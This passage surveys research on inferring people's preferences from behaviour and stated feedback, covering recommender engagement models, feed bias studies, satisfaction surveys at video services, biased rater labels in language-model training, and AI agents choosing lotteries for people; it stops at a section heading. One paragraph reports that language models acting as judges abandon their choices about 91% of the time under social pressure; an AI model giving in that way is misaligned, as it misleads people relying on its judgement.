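In the model, a user consumes one item after another, and two "selves" share control:

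- The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while still interested. After each item, the interest continues with probability q. Once it ends, further items are worth nothing.
- Each item uses up time that would have been worth W elsewhere.
- After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, and the user then continues without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay.
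- The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and correctly foresees what a session will be worth on average.

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. They measure welfare by the reflective self's preferences, which gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the reflective self wants, and the second covers those the user consumes only because the impulsive self keeps going. If the welfare formula gives a negative number, the user never opens the app. The next table shows the results for v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8 as the content becomes more moreish.

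| Moreishness p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 0 (would be 14) | 0 (would be −4) |

A company that tracked only session length would see steady improvement until the user suddenly quit. In this example, sessions are longest at p = 0.83, where the user gains nothing from them.

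Longer sessions can also mean higher welfare. If p is 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.89, the average session again grows from five items to nine, but welfare rises from 5 to 9. Session length alone does not show whether those nine items were worth 9 to the user or 1.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it is either more moreish than the best content or holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second case includes a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Suppose the short version has v = 3 and q = 0.5, and the long one has v = 1.5 and q = 0.8. With no moreishness, the user watches two items of the short version for a welfare of 4, or five items of the long one for a welfare of 2.5.

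Moreishness isn't always harmful either, because content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable. If v = 2 + 0.8p in the first example, welfare rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5 and then falls, but sessions keep getting longer until p reaches about 0.90. Maximising engagement works well if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, but a company can't tell from session lengths whether those conditions hold.

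The model is too optimistic because it assumes that users foresee their own behaviour, which implies that nobody opens an app that leaves them worse off on average. A naive user, who expects to stop after five items, would open the app in the last row of the table and lose 4. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which some people appeared happier after researchers had them stop using social media. The assumption that users are naive fits that finding better.

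### Predicting behaviour and inferring a mental state

A year later, the same three researchers and Jens Ludwig generalised the argument in *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023). They point out that many algorithms predict behaviour when their designers want to know a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's considered judgement. They call this an inversion problem because the designer has to work backwards from the behaviour to the state that produced it.

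Their analogy is sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to return, and someone has to apply the physics of sound in water to turn that time into a distance. Inferring what people want from their behaviour requires psychology in the same way. Collecting more clicks does not help a designer who doesn't know how wants turn into clicks, just as more echoes would not help a commander who didn't know the speed of sound.

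The problem extends beyond recommenders. Programs that read X-rays are often trained on radiologists' diagnoses, and studies suggest that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A program that predicts the diagnoses perfectly will also reproduce the errors caused by fatigue. Kleinberg and colleagues know of no program that corrects for this, and the training data typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

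Designers can get some evidence of what people would choose after full consideration by comparing behaviours that involve different amounts of thought. Suppose people favour posts from their own social group by 6 percentage points when they pause while scrolling and by 4 points when they comment. The bias in a fully considered choice is probably smaller, but the data don't show by how much. If the bias falls in a straight line, another equal increase in thought would bring it to 2 points, but if the decline levels off, it might stay near 4. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that psychologists need to supply the shape of this curve, and that most psychological theories give only its direction.

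The sonar analogy makes the task look easier than it is, since engineers can check a sonar reading by measuring the distance another way. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that nobody can measure a person's "true" preferences, so they instead use what the person would choose with more deliberation. Using that choice as the standard is a normative assumption, like the ones Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable.

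In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues recommend experiments that change the circumstances of a choice, because an algorithm trained in one setting can mistake the effect of that setting for a preference. For example, people save more for retirement when deductions come automatically from future raises than when they come from present income. An algorithm trained on people saving one way would wrongly infer the preferences of people saving the other way.

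They also suggest comparing new users with experienced ones to detect habits, tracking behaviour over longer periods, and training on people already in the desired state, such as safe drivers. The last suggestion needs care, because happy users may be happy for reasons unrelated to what they watch.

### Hurried choices and two Facebook algorithms

Quick choices tend to be more prejudiced than slow ones, according to a large body of psychological research. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether algorithms trained on quick choices favour people's own group more than algorithms trained on slower choices do.

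In their experiments, participants chose four films from 42. Each film came with a real review and a randomly assigned reviewer's name that suggested a race and gender. The researchers told some participants they had only five minutes and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. They told the others they had 15 minutes, which was plenty. They then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same held-out participants.

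| Advantage for films with an own-group reviewer | Rushed | Unhurried |
|---|---|---|
| People's choices, experiment 1 (981 people) | 3.1 points | 1.4 points |
| People's choices, experiment 2 (753 white men) | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Algorithm's ranking, experiment 1 | 2.7 places | about 1 place |
| Algorithm's ranking, experiment 2 | 3.3 places | 1.9 places |

The first experiment fits the theory. In the second, neither group's choices showed a statistically significant gap, and the gap was smaller in the rushed group. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages out much of the random variation in choices, so a bias can be visible in its rankings when it is hard to detect in the data. This could explain why a small bias became visible, but not why it was larger in the algorithm trained on the rushed choices. Ranking also turns tiny differences in predicted choice rates, including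 those that arose by chance, into differences of at least one place in the ranking.

Agan (2025) has registered a larger version of the experiment, also called *Automating Automaticity*, with 1,600 white men in each of two comparisons and a one-minute limit in one of them. The registry lists no results. Each comparison is large enough to detect a 2.1-point difference between rushed and unhurried people. The original experiment had fewer participants and found a difference of only 1.7 points, so the laboratory evidence that hurry itself increases the bias is still weak.

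Facebook provides stronger evidence on whether a real recommender favours people's own group. Agan and colleagues had 662 American users share their screens and rate how much they wanted to see the friends' posts that appeared among the first 60 in their News Feed. Research staff noted the apparent race of each friend who had posted. Among posts that users rated equally, those from their own racial group appeared 1.19 places higher.

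A subset of 436 users also went through the first 60 suggestions in People You May Know, which recommends new friends. The researchers detected no advantage for the user's own group in these suggestions, and could rule out one larger than 0.19 places. Among 200 users in India, with groups defined by religion, the News Feed gap was 1.11 places. The gap in friend suggestions was about 0.2 places, although the sample was too small to rule out a gap of 0.8.

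In a separate survey, 300 people reported thinking more carefully about adding a friend than about reacting to a post, which would explain the contrast between the algorithms. But Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the two algorithms differ in other ways. Users also rated posts by how much they wanted to see them, but suggested friends by how familiar they were, and people can be familiar with someone they don't want to add.

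### Ranking by what people say they want

A company can ask a small sample of users what they want, train a model to predict their answers, and use the predictions to rank content for everyone. Two large video services reported tests of this in January 2026.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which randomly chosen viewers rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. Meta trained a small model to predict these ratings, partly from the main recommender's predictions. When the new model identified a video as a true interest, it was right 63.2% of the time, compared with 48.3% for Meta's earlier rule of thumb.

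Meta then modestly boosted videos with high predicted interest and moved those with low predicted interest down. In a randomised test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

The rise in both satisfaction and engagement suggests that the old ranking was missing videos people wanted, but it does not show that people spent the amount of time they wanted to. Someone who meant to stop half an hour ago might still say that the current video matches their interests, so the survey could miss the unwanted items in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

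Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, asks some viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?" Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that the question appears on about 0.5% of views, and that viewers click on it less than 2% of the times it appears. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, so in ordinary training the data on clicks and viewing times would far outweigh the answers.

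Li and colleagues therefore used a separate part of the network for the answers, including small adapters like those used to train Centaur. They then trained the main model to rank satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones, using a method from language model training. They report consistent gains in satisfaction in large live tests, and Kuaishou now uses the system.

Milli and colleagues studied the political content that people see on Twitter. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, they rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher than the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets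 among the latest. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger and more hostility towards political opponents.

When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by these stated preferences, the top ten were less angry and less partisan. But most of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking the less hostile of equally rated tweets higher avoided much of this problem. The pool was small, and about half of it had been selected for engagement, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side.

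Return visits are another possible signal. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a return visit reveals more about what a person wants on reflection than another minute of scrolling does. Milli and colleagues cite a recommender by Agarwal and colleagues that uses the timing of return visits in this way. Meta also reports better retention in its test, without giving a figure. The argument is weaker for people who open an app out of habit, and the phone study found that habit explains part of people's use.

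### Biases in the answers

Surveys are also biased, partly because some people are more likely to answer than others. Suppose half of an app's viewers are frequent users, of whom 3% answer and 80% are satisfied, and the other half are occasional users, of whom 1% answer and 40% are satisfied. The raw answers show 70% satisfaction, although only 60% of viewers are satisfied. Counting each occasional user's answer three times corrects this, and Meta weights its responses for the same purpose. *USM* (2024) also proposes a correction for survey bias in recommenders. But weighting can't help if annoyed people in both groups ignore the question, unless the data can be used to identify them.

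People may also give answers that make them look good. In the Facebook study, users might have overstated their interest in posts from other racial groups, which would make the News Feed look more biased than it was. Agan and colleagues reply that users did not know the study was about race, and that none of the 50 they asked guessed it. They also argue that users would have had to keep a running tally across 60 posts to hide a preference, which is less convincing because a user could rate each such post a little higher. Their better argument is that the same tendency should have affected the ratings of suggested friends, where they found no gap, though the rating questions were different, which weakens the comparison.

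Morewedge and colleagues object that people often can't explain their preferences, because they know what they prefer but not how they came to prefer it. They conclude that stated preferences should supplement behaviour, not replace it. Meta and Kuaishou ask people only whether they like something, and the objection is weaker against that question than against asking why they like it.

A survey answer can also be as impulsive as a click. Kuaishou's question can appear after seven seconds of viewing, and viewers answer it with one tap. Li and colleagues designed it to capture the immediate experience, and they checked it by showing that satisfied viewers also engage more with the video. This check shows that the answers are not random, but it can't show that they correct the errors in engagement, because it compares them with engagement itself.

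Even biased surveys can help compare two versions of a recommender. If everyone overstates their satisfaction by the same amount, the difference between two randomly assigned groups is still correct. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan suggest checking whether changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction, and asking people how long they had wanted to stay. At p = 0.8 in the table, users would report wanting five items and consuming nine. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising the gap between desired and actual use, because it is zero for anyone who never opens the app.

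Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, propose that algorithms take a more active role as "thought partners" that help people work out what they want. This might produce more considered answers than a one-tap survey, but the algorithm's questions can also influence those answers.

### How recommendations change what they measure

A recommender learns partly from the effects of its own earlier choices, the simplest of which is on what people see. Suppose two videos are equally good, and each gets a click from 20% of the people who notice it. If 100 people notice the top video and only 50 scroll down to the second, the first gets 20 clicks and the second gets 10. A system that counts clicks will rate the first video twice as good and keep it at the top. Search engines have reduced this error by using eye-tracking studies to estimate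 how often people look at each position. *The Inversion Problem* gives this as an example of a successful, though partial, inversion.

The same process can amplify a bias. For 104 of the Facebook users, people from the user's own racial group wrote 44.7% of the ten posts the user most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten in the News Feed, and 59.9% of the last ten the user reacted to or commented on. Agan and colleagues call this a "double penalty" because the algorithm shows fewer posts from other groups and users then engage with fewer of those they see. If the algorithm learns from that engagement, its next ranking will be based on an even more one-sided record.

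Recommendations also affect more lasting choices. People tend to follow accounts that appear in their feeds, so Twitter's chronological feed partly reflected what its algorithm had shown them earlier. Writers may also produce more of what the algorithm promotes. Milli and colleagues note that, for both reasons, comparing the two feeds at one moment can miss part of the algorithm's influence.

Morewedge and colleagues cite evidence that recommenders alter what people prefer and reduce the variety of what they see and buy. The researchers advise retraining the algorithm or building a new one when preferences change. Retraining keeps the algorithm's predictions accurate, but it also treats the new preferences as the right target, even if the recommender created them.

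Suppose someone watches 20 minutes of cookery and 10 minutes of politics a day, and after six months of recommendations watches an hour of politics a day. A system trained to raise engagement over those six months has succeeded, whether the person discovered a real interest or acquired a habit they dislike. Tracking behaviour for longer, as Morewedge and colleagues suggest, could reveal regret, but if the target is still engagement, the longer period also rewards the system for creating habits.

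The evidence for lasting changes in political attitudes is weaker. Milli and colleagues found that people felt worse about their political opponents immediately after reading the algorithm's tweets. But they also cite a 2023 study of Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms, in which Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on hostility between political camps two weeks to three months after their experiment began. That experiment could not capture changes in what everyone else posts, because changing one user's ranking leaves the rest of the platform as it was.

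## Biased human feedback in the training of language models

Developers of language models can pay people to compare answers instead of relying on clicks. But if many of these raters wrongly prefer the same kind of answer, the reward model trained on their comparisons gives such answers high scores, and the language model learns to produce them.

A question by Tversky and Kahneman shows how such a mistake can arise. It describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. That cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A rater who makes this mistake will prefer a language model's wrong answer to the right one.

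### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let the Boltzmann model's β vary from one comparison to the next. A separate language model, the judge, estimates the probability D that the rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β falls. For the larger of their two datasets, θ = 0.40 and k = 30, so a choice with D = 0.2 has a β of almost 1 and a choice with D = 0.5 has a β of about 0.05.

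Because D describes the chosen answer rather than the question, a rater who knows some statistics and correctly picks "bank teller" keeps a high β, even though the question misleads most people.

To see how low β has to be, suppose four raters compare the same two answers. Three choose the biased answer and one chooses the sound one. Let d be the reward of the sound answer minus the reward of the biased one, and let σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The reward model minimises

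loss = −ln σ(β_sound × d) − 3 × ln σ(−β_biased × d)

At d = 0 the slope of this loss is (3 × β_biased − β_sound)/2. Training changes d to reduce the loss, so d becomes positive, favouring the sound answer, only if β_biased is less than a third of β_sound. The next table gives the value of d that minimises the loss when β_sound is 1.

| β for each biased comparison | Learned advantage of the sound answer |
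|---|---|
| 1 | −1.10 |
| 0.5 | −0.58 |
| 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 2.45 |

If there were five biased comparisons for each sound one, the limit would be a fifth. Lowering β by the same factor for every comparison doesn't help, because the biased comparisons still outweigh the sound one by three to one.

A biased comparison raises the reward of the chosen answer whenever β is positive. Lowering β weakens this effect, and setting it to zero removes it, but neither reverses it. Of the four comparisons, only the sound one pushes the reward model towards the right preference. If all four raters choose the biased answer, the reward model learns either the wrong preference or nothing from that question, although it might still get the answer right by generalising from other questions. A negative β would reverse the effect of a biased comparison, but using one means trusting the judge over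 the rater.

### Results with simulated raters

Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The BRU dataset has 205 questions on 8 biases, including anchoring (relying too heavily on the first piece of information) and the sunk cost fallacy. The CogBias dataset has about 30,000 cases on 30 biases. They used 29 of these biases, leaving out stereotyping because they consider it a social bias.

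The human feedback was simulated. For each question, a sound answer was paired with a biased one, and the biased answer was marked as preferred in three out of four comparisons.

They used the comparisons to train reward models, then used those models to train Mistral-7B, a small open language model. Before this training, Mistral chose the sound answer on CogBias 42.4% of the time. This rose to 67.6% with adjusted β, but fell to under 2% when β was fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, or set at random. The fixed values all failed for the reason shown by the arithmetic above. A random β fails for much the same reason, since it is no lower on average for biased comparisons than for sound ones.

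The model trained with the adjusted β scored 49.2% on BRU, compared with 9–10% for the alternatives. Its 8.3-point improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant, as there were only 21 test questions. A version that used only how likely the question was to provoke a bias, ignoring which answer the rater had chosen, scored 9.4%. It lowered β for sound and biased choices alike, so the biased majority still determined what the model learned.

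Horter and colleagues also varied the share of biased labels in CogBias:

| Biased labels for each sound one | Sound answers with β = 1 | Sound answers with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The first row shows that the improvement comes from the judge. With equal numbers of biased and sound labels, the labels cancel out, and only the judge provides information about which answer is sound. The trained model chose the sound answer 82.7% of the time, close to the 82.2% of pairs in which the judge had identified the biased answer on a separate set of questions.

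The steep formula also gives the judge a lot of influence. If the judge barely distinguishes two answers, scoring the biased one 0.52 and the sound one 0.48, their β values are 0.027 and 0.083, so the biased answer's β is already just under a third of the sound one's. The method therefore largely replaces the raters' majority with the judge's verdicts. Horter and colleagues didn't compare the method with a reward model trained directly on those verdicts, which might have done as well without any human labels.

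The results for individual biases also depended on how accurately the judge detected them. For the 21 biases it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the trained model improved on the fixed-β version by over 80 percentage points. For the four it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the gain was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases that the judge systematically got wrong, and reversed its scores for those. A developer would need similar examples for every bias of interest.

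The test shows that the formula works when its assumptions hold. Real comparisons are messier, because an answer that contains a fallacy may also be clearer, kinder or more complete than the alternative.

### How real raters behave

Measurements of real raters show that many of their answers are unstable, but provide less evidence about textbook biases. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once. One person in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of language models' answers, gave the same exchange ("Hello" followed by an offer of help) scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

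They found 44 cases in PRISM where someone's ratings of the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 of these as "non-attitudes", meaning the person had no real preference. In another 14, people seemed to have constructed their preferences on the spot. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points one time and 54 another, perhaps because it can look either balanced or evasive. These counts cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

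In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were, and the wording affected their ratings. When two requests meant the same thing, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater scored two equivalent requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

The less consistent half of the raters scored requests 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is not just symmetric noise. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, though, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The pattern also does not show that the stricter raters were right.

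*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters would notice if their choices were changed. Fifty people compared pairs of answers and then explained each choice. In 200 cases, the page asking for the explanation presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice the swap in 91% of these cases. One participant praised a rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it said that Lucifer was a planet.

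The 91% figure shows that a rater's explanation is poor evidence that the recorded choice was theirs, so asking raters for their reasons is a limited check on biased labels. The figure is not an error rate for ordinary labels, because nobody swaps the answers in normal work and the participants' original choices may have been sound.

Wu also found that developers could easily miss bad labels. Wu trained reward models on a standard dataset after flipping a random share of its labels. Flipping 10% lowered the models' accuracy at predicting preferences by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving at 16% wrong labels for a small model and at 33% for a larger one. Flipping the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, but flipping those of the 30% with the largest gaps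 left it largely intact.

A language model acting as a judge also has weaknesses. Wu had 15 models choose between answers and then challenged their choices. Under explicit social pressure, the typical model gave up its choice about 91% of the time. Horter and colleagues did not put their judge under such pressure, but a judge that sees the rater's choice might tend to agree with it.

Raters' working conditions could cause errors that many of them share. If everyone is tired at the end of a shift, for instance, averaging over more raters on the same shift won't remove the effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) calls such bias a "plausible and testable source of distortion" and proposes a way to audit for it.

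### Building prospect theory into training

Developers can change the training objective to reflect how people value outcomes, instead of giving some comparisons less weight. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses prospect theory to do this. The method needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, and it trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model.

For each answer, let r be the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become than it was under a reference model, usually the language model before this training. The reference point z is an estimate of the average change across the model's answers. The value of an answer is then

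v = λ_good × σ(c × (r − z)) for a good answer

v = λ_bad × σ(c × (z − r)) for a bad one

Training raises v, so good answers become more probable and bad ones less probable. The constant c, which Ethayarajh and colleagues write as β, sets how quickly the value levels off. If c is 0.1 and z is 2, raising r from 10 to 30 for a good answer increases its value by 0.25, but raising it from 30 to 50 adds only 0.05. This matches prospect theory, in which people are less sensitive to changes further from the reference point.

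The same curve protects the model from some labelling errors. Suppose a rater accidentally marks a terrible answer with an r of −50 as good. The curve is almost flat there, so this label has about a forty-fifth of the influence it would have at the reference point. But the model may also fail to learn from difficult examples with correct labels.

KTO matched or outperformed DPO, a popular method that trains on pairs of answers, for models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison, replacing DPO with KTO raised a model's score on school mathematics problems from 40.0% to 53.5%. Making KTO's value function a straight line, so that it no longer levelled off, reduced the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 52.6% to 6.1%.

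These results support the shape of the curve, but they are weak evidence that KTO works because it models people well. By default, KTO leaves out loss aversion, the best-known part of prospect theory, by setting λ_good and λ_bad both to 1. When Ethayarajh and colleagues made bad answers count twice as much as good ones, close to Tversky and Kahneman's coefficient of 2.25, the reasoning score fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. They suggest that producing good answers matters more than avoiding bad ones on most benchmarks, but that the opposite may be true for preventing toxic answers. They also say that people almost certainly judge text differently from gambles for money.

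KTO wouldn't solve the problem in Horter and colleagues' simulation either. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that when raters disagree about two answers, KTO with its default settings shifts the model towards the one the majority prefers. If three quarters of the raters commit the same fallacy, KTO shifts the model towards that fallacy.

KTO leaves out the other part of prospect theory, the distortion of probabilities, because people never see all the answers a model might give. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, add it by assuming that people misjudge the probabilities of a model's outputs in the same way as they misjudge the probabilities of money prizes. They did not measure how people misjudge the probabilities of outputs, which they say is intractable for such a large range of outputs.

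In practice, their method changes training in two ways. It regularly updates the reference model to a recent version of the model being trained, and it limits how large a change it counts in the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). If the reference model gives a token a probability of 1% and the new model gives it 10%, the true ratio is 10, but the method counts it as 4.48. Liu and colleagues proved that a similar limit in existing training methods is a special case of sampling according to prospect theory's distorted probabilities.

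Models usually learn better from fresh answers of their own than from a fixed collection of other models' answers. In tests of following instructions, fresh answers led to win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high. The two changes closed this gap, and one of the methods then trained over six times faster than it did with fresh answers. As with KTO, however, the evidence supports the training method better than the psychological explanation. Most of the gain came from updating the reference model, which doesn't depend on any particular distortion of probability, and the changes also helped with mathematics, where a program can check the answer and human perception seems irrelevant.

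### Changing how people are asked

Developers can also keep the assumed model and help people give answers that fit it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a delivery game in which people compared short sections of two routes. Each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the destination adds 50.

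Suppose each move scores −1 and a coin scores +1. One route goes three moves away from the destination and picks up a coin, for a total of −2. The other goes three moves towards it, for a total of −3. Most training methods assume that people compare these totals, known as partial returns, and so prefer the first route. But a person may well prefer the second, because the first leaves them six moves further from the destination and the coin makes up for only one of those moves. Comparing routes by how far they fall short of the best decisions is called the regret model. If someone uses regret and the system assumes partial return, it will conclude that the person dislikes coins. This error comes entirely from the system's assumption, since the person made no mistake.

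Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of bringing people's choices closer to a chosen model:

- **Showing the numbers.** They displayed each route's partial return or regret. With about 40 people in each group, choices moved significantly towards whichever model the numbers came from. A real developer couldn't do this, because it requires knowing the reward function already.
- **Training people.** They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities. With 10 people in each group, this also worked for both models in the same game. In a new game, the training still worked for partial return but not for regret, perhaps because calculating regret had tired people out.
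- **Rewording the question.** They replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about immediate outcomes or one about better decision-making. With 9 people in each group, the first wording had a small but significant effect, and the second had no clear effect.

The choices often led to better reward functions too, but not always. People trained to use partial return followed it closely, but the system learned worse reward functions from their choices than from untrained people's. Training people to fit a model therefore doesn't guarantee that the system will learn what they want. In the new game, untrained people fitted the regret model better than trained people fitted partial return, which is a good reason to try changing the system's model before training people to fit it.

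Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried another rewording in a version of the game with random tunnels. They asked people which path they would prefer to start with, to encourage them to consider where each route ended, but the question moved their choices significantly towards the regret model. Developers should therefore test a new wording on a small group before using it widely.

All these experiments used simple games and few people. In most language model training, raters compare two single answers, so the distinction between partial return and regret makes little difference. It will matter more when raters compare long conversations or an AI agent's work over many steps.

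### Matching the remedy to the error

Lowering β suits recognisable mistakes that a fair number of raters avoid, such as the conjunction fallacy in the Linda problem. Developers can measure how common a mistake is by including questions with known answers. If a share p of raters make the mistake, biased comparisons must get less than (1 − p)/p of the weight of sound ones for the correct answer to prevail. That limit is a third at p = 0.75 and a ninth at p = 0.9, which leaves little room for errors by the judge.

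An explicit model of the bias is better for a mistake that nearly everyone makes, because it can reverse a majority. Suppose 70% of raters choose the longer of two equally good answers, which gives log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of 0.85. In a new pair, 60% choose the longer answer, which gives log-odds of 0.41. If length always adds the same amount, the difference in quality contributes 0.41 − 0.85 = −0.44, so the shorter answer is better even though most raters rejected it. Developers would need to measure the 0.85 in an experiment, using pairs of answers whose quality they know, and check that it holds for other kinds of answer.

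A judge that looks for known fallacies would not flag the rating of 10 for "Hello". Asking the same person the same question twice exposes such non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no real opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend dropping these answers or giving them less weight, and suggest repeating only a small subset of the questions to limit the cost. KTO's flattening curve may help with occasional mistakes in good-or-bad labels, but it can't identify a rater who has no opinion.

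Asking raters the same question again won't reveal that they understand it differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can still answer consistently. In this case, developers need to change the question or the instructions, and interview some raters to find out how they interpret the wording.

New instructions for raters can also change whose standards the model learns. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) examined OpenAI's public documents since 2017. They argue that training on human feedback resembles content moderation as well as a survey, because developers tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour. If a developer told raters to prefer informative answers over supportive ones, their labels would be more consistent, but the model would be learning the developer's preference.

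## AI agents that decide from a person's past choices

A reward model combines the preferences of many raters, but an agent that books a flight or picks an insurance policy has to act on one person's wishes. That person can describe what they want or let the agent infer it from their past choices. Descriptions tend to leave things out. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may get a very long layover because they didn't think to rule it out. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, use this example to introduce an experiment on which kind of information is more useful to an agent.

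### Thirteen choices or a written instruction

The participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. With those choices still in view, they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They then made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would compare these with the agent's. Each person's bonus could depend on an agent's choice, so they had a reason to write useful instructions. Ellis and Huang excluded six people whose instructions were uninformative and 23 who had pasted in text, leaving 267 participants.

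The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. For each person, one agent received the 13 choices and another received the instructions. The match rate is the share of the person's new choices that an agent predicted correctly.

| Information given to the agent | Match rate |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The person's instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
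| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

The agent given past choices did three percentage points better than the agent given instructions. This difference is statistically significant but equals less than half a choice in 13. It looks larger relative to the gains over an agent given no information, which were nine points for choices and six for instructions. An expected utility model with a fitted attitude to risk and Boltzmann errors matched 75% of choices, so the agent given past choices used the data about as well as a standard economic model does.

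Two past choices raised the match rate as much as the instructions did, as long as the choices came from the harder problems or from those designed to reveal patterns such as the common ratio effect. Two choices from easy problems raised it only to 68%, probably because nearly everyone answers those the same way.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave similar results, except when the choices and the instructions pointed to different options. In those cases, agents given both followed the instructions 67% of the time on Claude and 49% on GPT-5.4. Two assistants with the same information about a person could therefore make different decisions for them. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which may behave differently.

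The design favoured past choices in one respect, because many of the new problems were close variants of the old ones. A real agent might have to choose someone's insurance after seeing them buy flights. An instruction such as "avoid anything that could leave me with nothing" might guide that choice better than a record of airfares.

### Why the instructions fell short

People's instructions averaged 239 characters, and Claude's averaged 1,546. People used words such as "highest" and "chance" far more often, while Claude wrote more about expected value. Claude's instructions worked almost as well as the choices they came from, so the necessary information can be written down, but people find it hard to do so.

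People had the most difficulty conveying their preferences through instructions when their choices departed most from expected utility. Ellis and Huang counted how often each person reversed a preference in the way Allais described, or in the opposite way, up to a maximum of four. Among people with no reversals, instructions and past choices worked about equally well. Each reversal was associated with a match rate 4.1 percentage points lower from instructions and 2.6 points lower from choices. For someone with four reversals, the fitted match rate is about 61% from instructions and 68% from choices.

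Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more to explain. Someone who follows expected utility only has to describe how they value money, while someone who follows prospect theory also has to describe how they weigh probabilities. Carelessness could explain some of the reversals, since a person choosing at random would show two of the four on average. But it would not explain why the gap between the agents widened, because random choices would pull both match rates towards 50% and narrow the gap.

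People were also poor judges of which agent suited them. The agent that used their choices did better for 46% of participants and the one that used their instructions did better for 28%, with the rest tied. Excluding ties, 56% of people picked the better agent, which is not significantly different from chance. Most had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was that their expectations were inaccurate. Instead of asking people to pick, a designer could hold back a few of each person's choices and test both methods on those, although so few choices would give only a rough answer.

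### Training a model to share an attitude to risk

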